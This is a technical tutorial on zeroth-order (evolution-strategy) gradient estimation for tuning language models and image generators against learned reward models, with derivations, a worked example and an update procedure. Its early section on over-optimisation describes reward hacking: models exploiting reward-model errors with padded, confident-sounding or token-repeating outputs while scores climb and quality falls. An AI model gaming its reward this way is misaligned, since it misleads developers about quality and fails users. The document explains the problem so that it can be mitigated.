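# Zeroth-order gradient estimation for optimising AI systems against learned reward models

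## What is being optimised, and when to do it without gradients

Zeroth-order optimisation optimises a function using only its values. Most neural-network training uses backpropagation, which works backwards through the network to compute how a small change in each weight would change the final result. A zeroth-order method instead changes the weights slightly at random, measures how well each changed version does, and shifts the weights towards the changes that did well.

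Until recently researchers used such methods mostly on networks of a few million weights or fewer. Since 2023 they have applied them to language models with billions of weights, and to image and protein generators. When the goal is something like helpfulness or beauty, a second neural network, called a reward model, provides scores that stand in for human judgement. Those scores are noisy and sometimes wrong, and an optimiser follows them even where they are wrong.

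### The system, the reward model and the objective

Let $\theta$ be the list of adjustable numbers in the system and $d$ their count. In a language model, $\theta$ usually holds the weights, so $d$ can run to billions. In an image generator, $\theta$ can instead be the input noise, the vector of random numbers that the generator turns into a picture, while the weights stay fixed. In both cases, the system takes a prompt $x$ and produces an output $y$.

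Nobody has a formula for how helpful an answer is, so developers fit a reward model to human comparisons. Raters look at two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the reward model is usually an existing language model with a small added linear layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number, $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and output $y$. The comparisons for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, covered about 33,000 prompts.

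The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, connects the scores to the choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

A lead of one point means that raters should choose $y_1$ about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, place the formula in a family of models of human choice. In these models, a person scores each option as a shared value plus a private random term, then chooses the option with the higher score. The result is the Bradley–Terry model if the random term follows a Gumbel distribution, and the older Probit model if it follows a normal distribution.

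Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices in the data become as probable as possible. For each pair, with $y_c$ the chosen output and $y_r$ the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\log\left(1+e^{\,r(x,y_r)-r(x,y_c)}\right)$$

which shrinks as the chosen output pulls ahead. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the same recipe for image generators, with pictures in place of answers.

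This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two outputs for the same prompt. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores therefore doesn't change the loss, and the constant can differ between prompts. A score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another is thus weak evidence that the first output is better. Anyone comparing two versions of a system should score them on the same prompts.

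The objective is the expected score over prompts and outputs:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ is the distribution from which the system draws its output. For a language model, we cannot compute $J$ exactly, so we estimate it by drawing a batch of prompts, generating an answer to each, and averaging the scores. For a single picture from a deterministic generator $G$, the prompt is fixed and the noise vector determines the output, so there is nothing to average and $J(\theta)=r(x,G(\theta,x))$.

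Many published experiments use a rule-based reward, such as a program that checks whether an arithmetic answer is correct, instead of a learned reward model. A rule-based reward can still miss what the developer wanted, but it doesn't use a fitted network, so success with it is weaker evidence of how well a method works with a learned reward model.

### Noise, error and over-optimisation

Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 points for every extra hundred words in an answer, although users do not want the extra words. A developer uses it to score one version of a language model on 64 prompts. If the scores of single answers have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average of 64 scores has a standard deviation of $0.8/\sqrt{64}=0.1$ across repeated draws. This variation is evaluation noise, the random variation in a score that comes from the sampled prompts, the sampled outputs or a judge that is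 itself random. Its standard deviation, $s$, is 0.1 here and would fall to 0.01 if the developer scored 6,400 answers instead.

The bonus for length does not shrink with the sample. A version whose answers run a hundred words longer gains 0.3 points on any set of prompts, however large. This is reward-model error, the repeatable difference between the reward model's score and the true objective, which here is what users actually prefer. A measured score $\hat J$ is then a sum of three parts,

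$$\hat J(\theta)=J_{\text{true}}(\theta)+b(\theta)+\xi$$

where $b$ is the average reward-model error and $\xi$ the evaluation noise. Optimisers follow slopes, so the damage depends on how $b$ changes with $\theta$ and hardly at all on its size. A reward model that gave every answer five points too many would do no harm. One that gives a small bonus for each added word will, because there are always more words to add.

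Zhang and Ying list several causes of reward-model error: a preference model that misdescribes the raters, overfitting to the comparisons, and distribution shift, in which the tuned system starts to produce outputs unlike those the raters saw. They add that several different reward functions can often explain the same comparisons. When this happens, a developer cannot tell from the data alone whether raters liked an answer's length or its detail.

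If the developer keeps tuning against this reward model, score and quality will probably rise together for a while. Later, the easiest way left to raise the score is to make answers longer. The score then keeps climbing while users' satisfaction stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised model scores higher even on new prompts, but the score no longer tracks quality. His examples include verbose, confident-sounding answers and the repetition of rare tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes).

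The most common safeguard limits how far the tuned system may move from the original. KL divergence measures that distance:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original system, the reference. It is zero when the two distributions agree. If the tuned model always gives one particular long answer, and the original gave that answer one time in twenty, the divergence is $\log 20$, or about 3. Developers usually subtract $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ from the objective, and a larger $\beta$ holds the system closer to its starting point. The penalty is blunt, since it charges for a useful change at the same rate as for a harmful one. It does not require derivatives, but it does require the probability of each output under both models. Language models supply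 these probabilities. A deterministic image generator does not, and methods that adjust its input noise have to keep the noise itself close to the distribution that the generator expects.

### Three ways to raise the score

One way to optimise $\theta$ is to backpropagate through both the reward model and the system. Together they form a function from $\theta$ to a number, and if every step of it is smooth, a single backward pass gives the derivative with respect to each of the $d$ adjustable numbers. The developer needs the weights of both networks and enough memory to hold their intermediate results. Image generators often fit this scheme, but language models do not fit it directly, because they pick discrete tokens and that choice has no derivative. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models*, cite two earlier methods,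 ReNO and ORIGEN, that tune the input noise this way. They also warn that the resulting gradients can reflect accidental local sensitivities of the networks and miss meaningful changes in the picture.

The policy gradient avoids differentiating the reward. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the gradient of the objective becomes an average that one can estimate from samples:

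$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

The system generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and the update makes the answer more likely in proportion to its score. In practice, developers first subtract a baseline, such as the average score, so that answers scoring below it become less likely. The update needs only a number from the reward model, so the reward model can be a black box, but the developer still needs the system's output probabilities and must backpropagate through the system.

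That backward pass takes a lot of memory. *GRZO* (2026), a paper on zeroth-order tuning of language models, lists what the machine has to store: activations, gradients and the optimiser's running statistics, all of which grow linearly with the size of the model. Other networks take up memory too. Besides the model in training, Lambert counts the reward model and a frozen reference copy for the KL penalty. PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, adds a value network, another large model that is trained during the run to predict the expected reward. GRPO, a later algorithm, drops the value network and instead compares several answers to the same prompt.

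The remaining way is to perturb $\theta$ and score the results. The developer draws $K$ random perturbations, adds each one separately to $\theta$, runs the system, and records the average score of each version. The average of the perturbations, weighted by those scores, estimates the uphill direction. The developer only needs to be able to set $\theta$ and read the scores. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that the procedure uses only inference, the ordinary running of the model, so no gradients or activations need to stay in memory. The reward model still has to run somewhere, and so does the reference copy if the developer wants a KL penalty.

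Although their memory needs differ, the policy gradient and the perturbation method both try random variations and reinforce those that score above average. The policy gradient varies the outputs, so it needs a backward pass to compute how each output's probability depends on the weights. A perturbation method varies the weights $\theta$ directly, using a distribution that the developer chose and whose formula is known, so it needs no backward pass.

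Backpropagation returns $d$ derivatives at once, whereas a zeroth-order method gets only one number about a $d$-dimensional space from each perturbation it scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) cites classical lower bounds which suggest that convergence slows in proportion to the size of the model. Zeroth-order methods have worked much better on large pretrained models than those bounds imply, but the bounds explain why few people tried them.

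### When to perturb and score

Developers can train a language model with a policy gradient even when the reward has no derivative, because a policy gradient never differentiates the scorer. The same is true when they can reach the scorer only as a service that takes prompts and outputs and returns numbers. Papers on zeroth-order tuning commonly open with the point that many rewards have no derivative. *GRZO* lists accuracy, the F1 score and reward signals, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* lists human preference scores and safety standards. Such rewards do rule out backpropagation through the scorer, but a policy gradient doesn't need it.

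Memory is the stronger argument there for working without gradients. A machine that can run a model may have far too little memory to backpropagate through it, which rules out both gradient methods. The 2023 paper reports using about one-twelfth of the memory of ordinary fine-tuning for a model with 13 billion weights, though on labelled language tasks without a reward model. Zeroth-order methods also need to improve on training only a small set of added weights, which saves memory too.

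Qiu and colleagues also point out that their method needs only one reward for a whole response and does not have to assign credit to individual tokens. This is less of an advantage than it may seem when optimising against a learned reward model, because such models normally score the whole response anyway, and several policy-gradient algorithms give every token the same credit.

Older diffusion models turn noise into a picture over many small random steps. Each step has a probability, and several teams have built policy gradients on those probabilities. Newer deterministic generators make the picture in one step or a few, with no randomness after the initial noise, so these policy-gradient methods can't be applied to them, as Kim and colleagues observe. Backpropagation through the generator and reward model is still possible if both are differentiable and fit in memory. Otherwise, perturbation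 is the only option. Kim and colleagues give the example of a protein-structure generator whose reward model is too large for efficient backpropagation.

If a developer has the weights, enough memory and a smooth path from $\theta$ to the score, gradients are the natural first choice because they provide far more information per evaluation. Some researchers prefer perturbation even then because they think it makes training go better. Qiu and colleagues claim that it gives steadier runs and less reward hacking. This empirical claim needs evidence from learned rewards in particular.

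### A short history

Evolution strategies, which improve a system by a score-weighted average of random perturbations, date back to work by Rechenberg and Schwefel in the 1970s. In 1992 Spall published simultaneous perturbation, which changes all the parameters at once and estimates the gradient from the resulting change in the function. From 2008 onwards, Wierstra and colleagues developed natural evolution strategies, which gave the score-weighted average a firmer mathematical basis. Salimans and colleagues applied evolution strategies to deep networks in 2017, on control tasks and games, with populations of 10,000 or more. In 2023 Malladi and colleagues introduced MeZO in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, adapting Spall's method so that tuning a language model takes no more memory than running it. In 2025 Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies with a population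 of only 30 to tune all the weights of billion-parameter language models on tasks with checkable answers. Their paper, *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

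## Forming a gradient estimate from scored perturbations

A single score measures one version of the system. To get a direction out of several scores, zeroth-order methods work with a blurred copy of the objective, called the smoothed objective:

$$J_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[J(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\big]$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a vector of $d$ independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and the perturbation scale $\sigma$ sets how far from $\theta$ the average reaches. The gradient of this blurred copy is an average of scored perturbations.

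### The smoothing identity

The perturbed point $z=\theta+\sigma\varepsilon$ follows a normal distribution centred on $\theta$, so we can write the average as an integral:

$$J_\sigma(\theta)=\int J(z)\,p(z-\theta)\,dz,\qquad p(z-\theta)\propto e^{-\|z-\theta\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

In this form $\theta$ appears only in the density $p$. Moving $\theta$ changes how much each point $z$ counts in the average and leaves $J(z)$ alone. The gradient of the density is $\nabla_\theta\,p(z-\theta)=p(z-\theta)\,(z-\theta)/\sigma^2$. Since $z-\theta=\sigma\varepsilon$, it follows that

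$$\nabla J_\sigma(\theta)=\int J(z)\,\frac{z-\theta}{\sigma^2}\,p(z-\theta)\,dz=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big]$$

The right-hand side contains values of $J$ but not its derivatives. A developer can therefore draw one $\varepsilon$, score the perturbed system, multiply $\varepsilon$ by the score and divide by $\sigma$. The result is a very rough estimate, but its expected value is exactly $\nabla J_\sigma(\theta)$. $J$ doesn't have to be differentiable or even continuous, as long as it doesn't grow so fast that the integral diverges. The derivation of the policy gradient uses the same step.

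Evaluation noise does not affect the identity if the noise averages to zero for every perturbation, but reward-model error does, because that error is part of $J$.

### Unbiased for which gradient?

On average, the random estimate exactly equals the gradient of $J_\sigma$, a function close to $J$ but generally with a different gradient. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, treats this as a change of viewpoint from the older finite-difference approach, which goes back to Kiefer and Wolfowitz in 1952. That approach approximates the gradient of $J$ itself. It needs $d+1$ evaluations and has a bias that averaging doesn't remove.

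Papers often blur the distinction. *Ancestral Reinforcement Learning* (Nakashima and Kobayashi, 2024) states that earlier work proved the estimate unbiased for the gradient of the objective itself. For a smooth objective, this is true only in the limit of small perturbations, as *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Ma and Huang, 2025) notes for a closely related estimator.

The difference between the gradients of $J_\sigma$ and $J$ can help or hurt. Suppose $\theta$ is a single number $x$ and the score jumps from 0 to 1 at $x=0$, as it might when a model starts to get a question right. At $x=-0.1$ the slope of $J$ is zero, so the true gradient doesn't show which way to move $x$. With $\sigma=0.1$, some perturbations cross the jump, and the slope of $J_\sigma$ is about 2.4. But if $J(x)=x^3$, the slope of $J_\sigma$ is $3x^2+3\sigma^2$, which is too large by $3\sigma^2$ everywhere.

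For smooth objectives there is a bound on the gap. If the gradient of $J$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then

$$\|\nabla J_\sigma(\theta)-\nabla J(\theta)\|\le \sigma L\,\mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon\|\le\sigma L\sqrt d$$

Dbouk, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2026), in *On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, prove this for perturbations of bounded size and point to a similar result for normally distributed ones. For a billion weights and $\sigma=0.001$, the bound is about $32L$, which guarantees very little. It assumes the worst curvature in every direction, but large pretrained models seem much flatter in most directions.

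### Baselines, one-sided and two-sided estimates

Subtracting a constant $c$ from every score leaves the expectation unchanged, because $\mathbb{E}[c\,\varepsilon]=c\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]=0$. Any number that does not depend on $\varepsilon$ can serve as the baseline, and a good choice makes an enormous difference to the variance. When $d$ is large, $\|\varepsilon\|^2$ is always close to $d$, so the mean squared length of an estimate from one perturbation is roughly

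$$\frac{d}{\sigma^2}\Big[\operatorname{Var}(\text{score})+(\text{mean score}-c)^2\Big]$$

If the scores average 3 and have a standard deviation of 0.1 across perturbations, the bracket is 9.01 without a baseline and 0.01 with $c=3$. A developer who left out the baseline would need about 900 times as many perturbations to get an equally accurate estimate, even though the average score from a learned reward model is arbitrary.

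One natural baseline is the score of the unperturbed system, which gives the one-sided estimate:

$$\hat g=\frac{J(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)-J(\theta)}{\sigma}\,\varepsilon$$

The two-sided, or antithetic, estimate scores each perturbation together with its mirror image:

$$\hat g=\frac{J(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)-J(\theta-\sigma\varepsilon)}{2\sigma}\,\varepsilon$$

Its expectation is also $\nabla J_\sigma$, because $-\varepsilon$ has the same distribution as $\varepsilon$. *Zeroth-order Random Subspace Algorithm for Non-smooth Convex Optimization* (2024) states that the plain, one-sided and two-sided forms are equal in expectation.

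What separates them is the error of each individual estimate. For a smooth $J$ with gradient $g$ and matrix of second derivatives $H$, a Taylor expansion gives

$$J(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\approx J(\theta)+\sigma\,g^\top\varepsilon+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\varepsilon^\top H\varepsilon$$

Only the middle term carries information about the gradient. The plain estimate keeps all three terms. The one-sided estimate removes $J(\theta)$, and the two-sided estimate also removes the curvature term, which is the same at $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$. However, $K$ two-sided directions take $2K$ evaluations, whereas $K$ one-sided directions take $K+1$, so a fixed number of evaluations covers only about half as many directions with the two-sided estimate.

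### The population estimate

With $K$ independent perturbations and scores $R_1,\dots,R_K$, the most convenient baseline is their mean $\bar R$, which takes no extra evaluation:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{(K-1)\,\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(R_i-\bar R)\,\varepsilon_i$$

The divisor is $K-1$ because $\bar R$ depends on $\varepsilon_i$. It includes $R_i$ with weight $1/K$, so subtracting it also removes a fraction $1/K$ of the signal. Dividing the sum by $K$ would give an estimate with expectation $\frac{K-1}{K}\nabla J_\sigma$, and dividing by $K-1$ corrects that. The correction lengthens the step by only about 3% for a population of 30, but doubles it for a population of two.

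*Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and Ye, 2026) gives this form, including the $K-1$, for adjusting an image generator's input noise when a learned preference model scores the images. The formula is the same whether $\theta$ holds weights or noise.

The mean of the perturbed scores is often a better baseline than $J(\theta)$. When a system is already well trained, most random perturbations make it worse, so nearly all the perturbed scores fall below $J(\theta)$. Subtracting the mean instead of $J(\theta)$ removes this shared drop, which contains no information about direction.

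### A worked example

Take $f(x)=-(x_1^2+4x_2^2)/2$ at the point $(2,1)$, where $f=-4$ and the gradient is $(-2,-4)$. Let $\sigma=0.1$. For the direction $(1,1)$, the two perturbed points are $(2.1,1.1)$ and $(1.9,0.9)$, with scores $-4.625$ and $-3.425$. The two-sided estimate is

$$\frac{-4.625-(-3.425)}{0.2}\,(1,1)=-6\,(1,1)=(-6,-6)$$

For the direction $(1,-1)$ the scores are $-3.825$ and $-4.225$, so the estimate is $2\,(1,-1)=(2,-2)$. The average of the two estimates is $(-2,-4)$, the exact gradient. The plain and one-sided forms, which use only the first point of each pair, do less well:

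| Form | From (1, 1) | From (1, −1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (−46.25, −46.25) | (−38.25, 38.25) | (−42.25, −4) |
| One-sided | (−6.25, −6.25) | (1.75, −1.75) | (−2.25, −4) |
| Two-sided | (−6, −6) | (2, −2) | (−2, −4) |

The score of $-4$ at the centre dominates the plain estimate. The one-sided average has an error of 0.25 in the first coordinate, which is the curvature term.

Neither two-sided estimate is accurate on its own, and the one from $(1,-1)$ has the wrong sign in the first coordinate. A small step along that estimate would still raise $f$, because on a quadratic without noise the two-sided estimate equals $(g^\top\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon$. Its inner product with the gradient is therefore $(g^\top\varepsilon)^2$, which is never negative.

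The answer is exact in this example because the function is quadratic and the directions form a complete orthogonal set. For a quadratic, the two-sided difference has no error from higher derivatives. Each direction has squared length $d$ (here 2), so the average of $\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_i^\top$ is the identity matrix. With randomly drawn directions, this is true only in expectation. A model with a billion weights would need a billion orthogonal directions and two billion evaluations, whereas practical populations range from one to a few dozen. Using so few directions leaves variance that grows with the number of weights, and evaluation noise, after division by $\sigma$, adds to it.

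The four scored points can also be treated as a population with mean score $-4.025$. Their deviations from the mean are $-0.6$, $0.6$, $0.2$ and $-0.2$, and the sum of the perturbations weighted by these deviations is $(-0.8,-1.6)$. Dividing by $K\sigma=0.4$ gives $(-2,-4)$ again. $K$ is the right divisor here because mirrored perturbations sum to zero, so subtracting the mean removes no signal. Using $K-1$, the correction for independent draws, would make the estimate a third too large.

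### Normalising the scores

Each update changes the system's parameters by the rule $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\hat g$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Reward models differ widely in the spread of their scores, so a learning rate that works for one may not work for another. Most recent work on language models therefore rescales the scores before using them as weights.

The usual choice is the z-score, $Z_i=(R_i-\bar R)/s_R$, where $s_R$ is the standard deviation of the scores across the population. Qiu and colleagues use the update

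$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}Z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

in which the learning rate absorbs the factor $1/\sigma$. They leave out mirrored pairs, ranking and more elaborate optimisers to keep the method simple. A paper of October 2026, *DART-ES* (2026), still uses this update, with a small constant added to $s_R$ so that the division does not fail when all the scores are equal.

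Z-scoring fixes the length of the population estimate without changing its direction. Independent perturbations in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, and each $\varepsilon_i$ has length close to $\sqrt d$. The squared z-scores sum to $K$, so the step has length about $\alpha\sqrt{d/K}$ regardless of the scores. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) gives $\alpha=\sigma/2$ and a population of 30 as typical for language models, which makes each step about 9% as long as a single perturbation $\sigma\varepsilon_i$. The step is this long whether the reward is steep or flat, and even when the score differences are only evaluation noise.

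Without z-scoring, the update's length is about $\alpha\,(s_R/\sigma)\sqrt{d/K}$, so steps shrink as the scores get closer together. Cho and Han's *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this self-annealing and argues that small populations need it. They compute one difference for each mirrored pair and z-score the differences. With only two pairs, the weights are then always $+1$ and $-1$, regardless of the gap between the two differences. If one pair shows a gain of 0.3 and the other a gain of 0.1, the update moves against the second direction, although that direction raised the score.

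Cho and Han tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and question classification (TREC). They rewarded correct answers directly, without a learned reward model. With two pairs and z-scores, accuracy collapsed towards zero in all six combinations of model and task. With the raw differences, no run collapsed, and accuracy improved in every combination except the smallest model on mathematics, where it held steady.

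The comparison supports a warning about very small populations, but it does not isolate the cause of the failures, because the z-scored runs also took much longer steps. Both versions used the same learning rate, and on a batch of 16 questions the smallest nonzero difference in accuracy is 1/16, which z-scoring turns into a weight of 1 if the other pair is tied. A lower learning rate might have prevented some of the failures. Learned reward models give continuous scores and rarely produce exact ties, but z-scoring two unequal values gives $+1$ and $-1$ for any kind of reward.

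#### Ranking

Ranking replaces each score by its place in the population. According to *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), Salimans and colleagues normalised by rank in 2017, and the z-score came into language-model tuning with Qiu and colleagues. In the version that *EA4LLM* (2025) gives, the worst perturbation gets weight $-1$, the best gets $+1$, and the rest are evenly spaced between them:

$$w_i=\frac{2\,\text{rank}(R_i)}{K-1}-1,\qquad \text{rank}(R_i)\in\{0,\dots,K-1\}$$

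The step length is again fixed, at about 60% of the z-scored length for a population of 30 and the same $\alpha$. Ranking also changes the direction. Suppose a reward model gives one of 30 perturbed models an absurdly high score and the others roughly equal ones. The outlier's z-score is about 5.4 and the others are near $-0.2$, so the update mostly copies a single perturbation. Under ranking, the outlier gets weight 1 and the runner-up gets 0.93. This helps protect against a reward model's occasional wild errors, but not against errors that raise many scores a little. The drawback is that a real and large improvement gets no more weight than a marginal one of the same rank. The weighted average also no longer estimates the gradient of $J_\sigma$. If all the scores tie, sorting still assigns a full set of ranks, and the system takes a full-length step in an arbitrary direction.

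#### FZOO and the case for a plain step

Dang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *FZOO*, divide a one-sided estimate by the standard deviation of the perturbed losses. This is close to z-scoring, but with the unperturbed loss as the baseline instead of the mean. They show why dividing by the standard deviation acts like dividing the gradient by its own length. For small perturbations, the variance of the losses is about $\sigma^2\|\nabla L\|^2$, where $L$ is now the loss, and the mean squared length of the estimate is about $\frac{K+d-1}{K}\|\nabla L\|^2$. The size of the gradient cancels in the ratio, so the step stays about the same length everywhere, with a larger multiplier on the estimate where the loss is flatter. Dang and colleagues describe this less exactly, as larger steps in flat regions and smaller ones in steep regions.

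FZOO's reported accuracy averaged three points higher than MeZO's across eleven language tasks, with a third of the forward passes. The main comparisons used supervised losses with no reward model. Dbouk and colleagues doubt that the normalisation explains the gain. They ran FZOO on OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, and recorded the standard deviations it used. They then ran an ordinary two-sided method with a fixed learning rate, equal to FZOO's divided by the average of those standard deviations. This method matched FZOO with one pair of evaluations per batch, 4.5 times fewer than FZOO used. FZOO became unstable when they reduced its population, which fits Cho and Han's warning about standard deviations computed from only a few scores.

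This result comes from a single model on a single task, and the good learning rate came from running FZOO first. But in other experiments in the same paper, well-tuned plain steps also do as well as normalised ones, though they work over a narrower range of learning rates. Normalisation seems to reduce tuning effort more than it improves the final result, which is still useful with a new reward model, whose score spread is unknown in advance.

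Ordinary training often uses Adam, an optimiser that gives every weight its own step size according to how large its past gradients were. That helps little here. The expected square of coordinate $k$ of a zeroth-order estimate is about

$$\frac{\|g\|^2+g_k^2}{K}+g_k^2$$

and when $K$ is much smaller than $d$, the first term, which is the same for every weight, dominates. Dbouk and colleagues checked Adam's running averages at the end of a run on Llama-3.2 1B. With zeroth-order estimates, the largest was less than twice the smallest. With backpropagation they spanned more than fourteen orders of magnitude. On nine combinations of model and task, again with supervised losses, the final scores of the zeroth-order version of Adam were within one point of the plain method's. One scale factor for the whole update is enough.

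### Does the distribution of the perturbations matter?

The derivation above assumed normal perturbations, but other distributions work if their mean is zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance. Rademacher perturbations set each coordinate to $+1$ or $-1$ by a coin flip, and ternary perturbations also allow 0. Spherical perturbations have a random direction and a fixed length. The choice slightly changes the function whose gradient is estimated. With spherical perturbations, for instance, $J_\sigma$ becomes an average over a solid ball.

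Ma and Huang showed that perturbations of fixed length, such as spherical and Rademacher ones, minimise the variance as the perturbation scale goes to zero. Their mean squared error for one direction is $(d-1)\|g\|^2$, compared with $(d+1)\|g\|^2$ for normal perturbations. The error for normal perturbations is therefore three times as large in the two-dimensional example, but only about two parts in a million larger for a model with a million weights.

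Dbouk and colleagues found that the choice of perturbation distribution had a negligible effect on the course of training when they tuned Llama-3.2 1B to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They tested normal, Rademacher, ternary and spherical perturbations with each of four zeroth-order optimisers. They used a supervised loss and tiny perturbations ($\sigma=10^{-6}$ by default), so their results don't show whether the distributions also behave alike with a learned reward model and coarse perturbations. There is little theoretical reason to expect a large difference, since normal perturbations in high dimensions all have nearly the same length.

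Speed is therefore the main reason to prefer one perturbation distribution over another. Dang and colleagues chose Rademacher perturbations because flipping signs takes less compute than multiplying by normal random numbers. Together with batching, this made evaluating eight perturbations 1.92 times as fast on a small model with 125 million weights.

Ma and Huang also identify a less familiar way to reach the minimum variance, which is to choose perturbations whose inner product with the gradient has constant magnitude. These perturbations make the estimate more accurate on coordinates where the gradient is large, but choosing them requires a prior estimate of the gradient. Ma and Huang claim an advantage only under specific conditions.

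### One update, step by step

The following procedure applies the z-scored population estimate to a language model's weights. It follows the implementation by Qiu and colleagues, with a reward model as the scorer.

1. Draw a batch of prompts and keep it for the whole update, so that every version answers the same ones.
2. Draw $K$ random seeds. Each seed can regenerate its perturbation $\varepsilon_i$ on demand, so the machine never has to store $K$ vectors as large as the model.
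3. For each seed, generate $\varepsilon_i$ and add $\sigma\varepsilon_i$ to the weights, one layer at a time.
4. Let the perturbed model answer the prompts, score the answers with the reward model, and record the average as $R_i$. Qiu and colleagues always take the most probable next token, which removes the noise of sampled outputs but also means that they optimise the model's single most likely answer.
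5. Regenerate $\varepsilon_i$ from its seed and subtract $\sigma\varepsilon_i$ to restore the weights. For a two-sided estimate, score the model at $\theta-\sigma\varepsilon_i$ as well before restoring it.
6. When all $K$ scores are in, compute their mean $\bar R$ and standard deviation $s_R$. Log $s_R$, because after z-scoring the step length no longer shows how far apart the scores were.
7. Set $Z_i=(R_i-\bar R)/(s_R+\delta)$, with $\delta$ a tiny constant such as $10^{-8}$. To keep the raw scale instead, use $R_i-\bar R$ as the weight and divide the sum in the next step by $(K-1)\sigma$ rather than $K$.
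8. Regenerate each perturbation once more and add $\frac{\alpha}{K}Z_i\varepsilon_i$ to the weights. Then start again with a new batch of prompts and new seeds.

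## Choosing how many perturbations to score and what to perturb

A practical population is tiny compared with the number of weights in a language model, so most of each gradient estimate is error.

### The cost of dimension

Suppose there is no evaluation noise and $\sigma$ is so small that the scores give the exact slope along each direction. One normal perturbation then yields the estimate $\hat g=(g^\top\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon$. Let $n=g/\|g\|$ be the direction of the gradient, $u$ the component of $\varepsilon$ along it, and $\varepsilon_\perp$ the rest of $\varepsilon$. Since $g^\top\varepsilon=\|g\|u$,

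$$\hat g=\|g\|\,u^2\,n+\|g\|\,u\,\varepsilon_\perp$$

The first term points along the gradient. Because $u^2$ has mean 1 and variance 2, this term is right on average, with a mean squared error of $2\|g\|^2$. The second term is pure error. It has $d-1$ independent directions to spread over, so its mean squared length is $(d-1)\|g\|^2$. Adding the two gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g-g\|^2=(d+1)\,\|g\|^2$$

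and averaging $K$ independent directions divides this by $K$. This agrees with the error that Ma and Huang give for normal perturbations. To make the typical error as short as the gradient itself, a developer would need $d+1$ perturbations.

When $K$ is much smaller than $d$, the error is about $\sqrt{d/K}$ times as long as the gradient, so the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient is about $\sqrt{K/d}$. For 30 perturbations of a model with 7 billion weights, the cosine is about 0.00007, an angle of 89.996 degrees. As *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) puts it, the update moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit it moves towards improvement.

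Earlier work used 10,000 perturbations, which on a network with a million weights would give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.1. Matching that on 7 billion weights would take about 70 million perturbations per update, yet Qiu and colleagues tuned models of this size with 30.

### Why a nearly perpendicular step can still help

Sideways movement does no harm where the ground is flat. To see how much this matters, take an objective that is locally quadratic, and let $Q$ be the matrix of its downward curvature, the negative of $H$. A step $\alpha\hat g$ then changes the objective by, on average,

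$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta J]\approx\|g\|^2\left[\alpha-\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\left(\frac{T}{K}+c\right)\right]$$

where $T$ is the trace of $Q$, the total curvature over all $d$ directions, and $c$ is the curvature along the gradient. With the best learning rate for each, the estimate achieves a fraction $K/(K+T/c)$ of the gain from the exact gradient.

The gain depends on $T/c$, roughly the number of directions that curve as strongly as the gradient direction, and not directly on the number of weights. If all 7 billion directions curve equally, 30 perturbations achieve about four billionths of the exact gradient's gain. If only 100 directions curve equally, including the gradient, and the rest are flat, 30 perturbations achieve 23% of it. The cosine between the estimated and exact gradients is 0.00007 in both cases.

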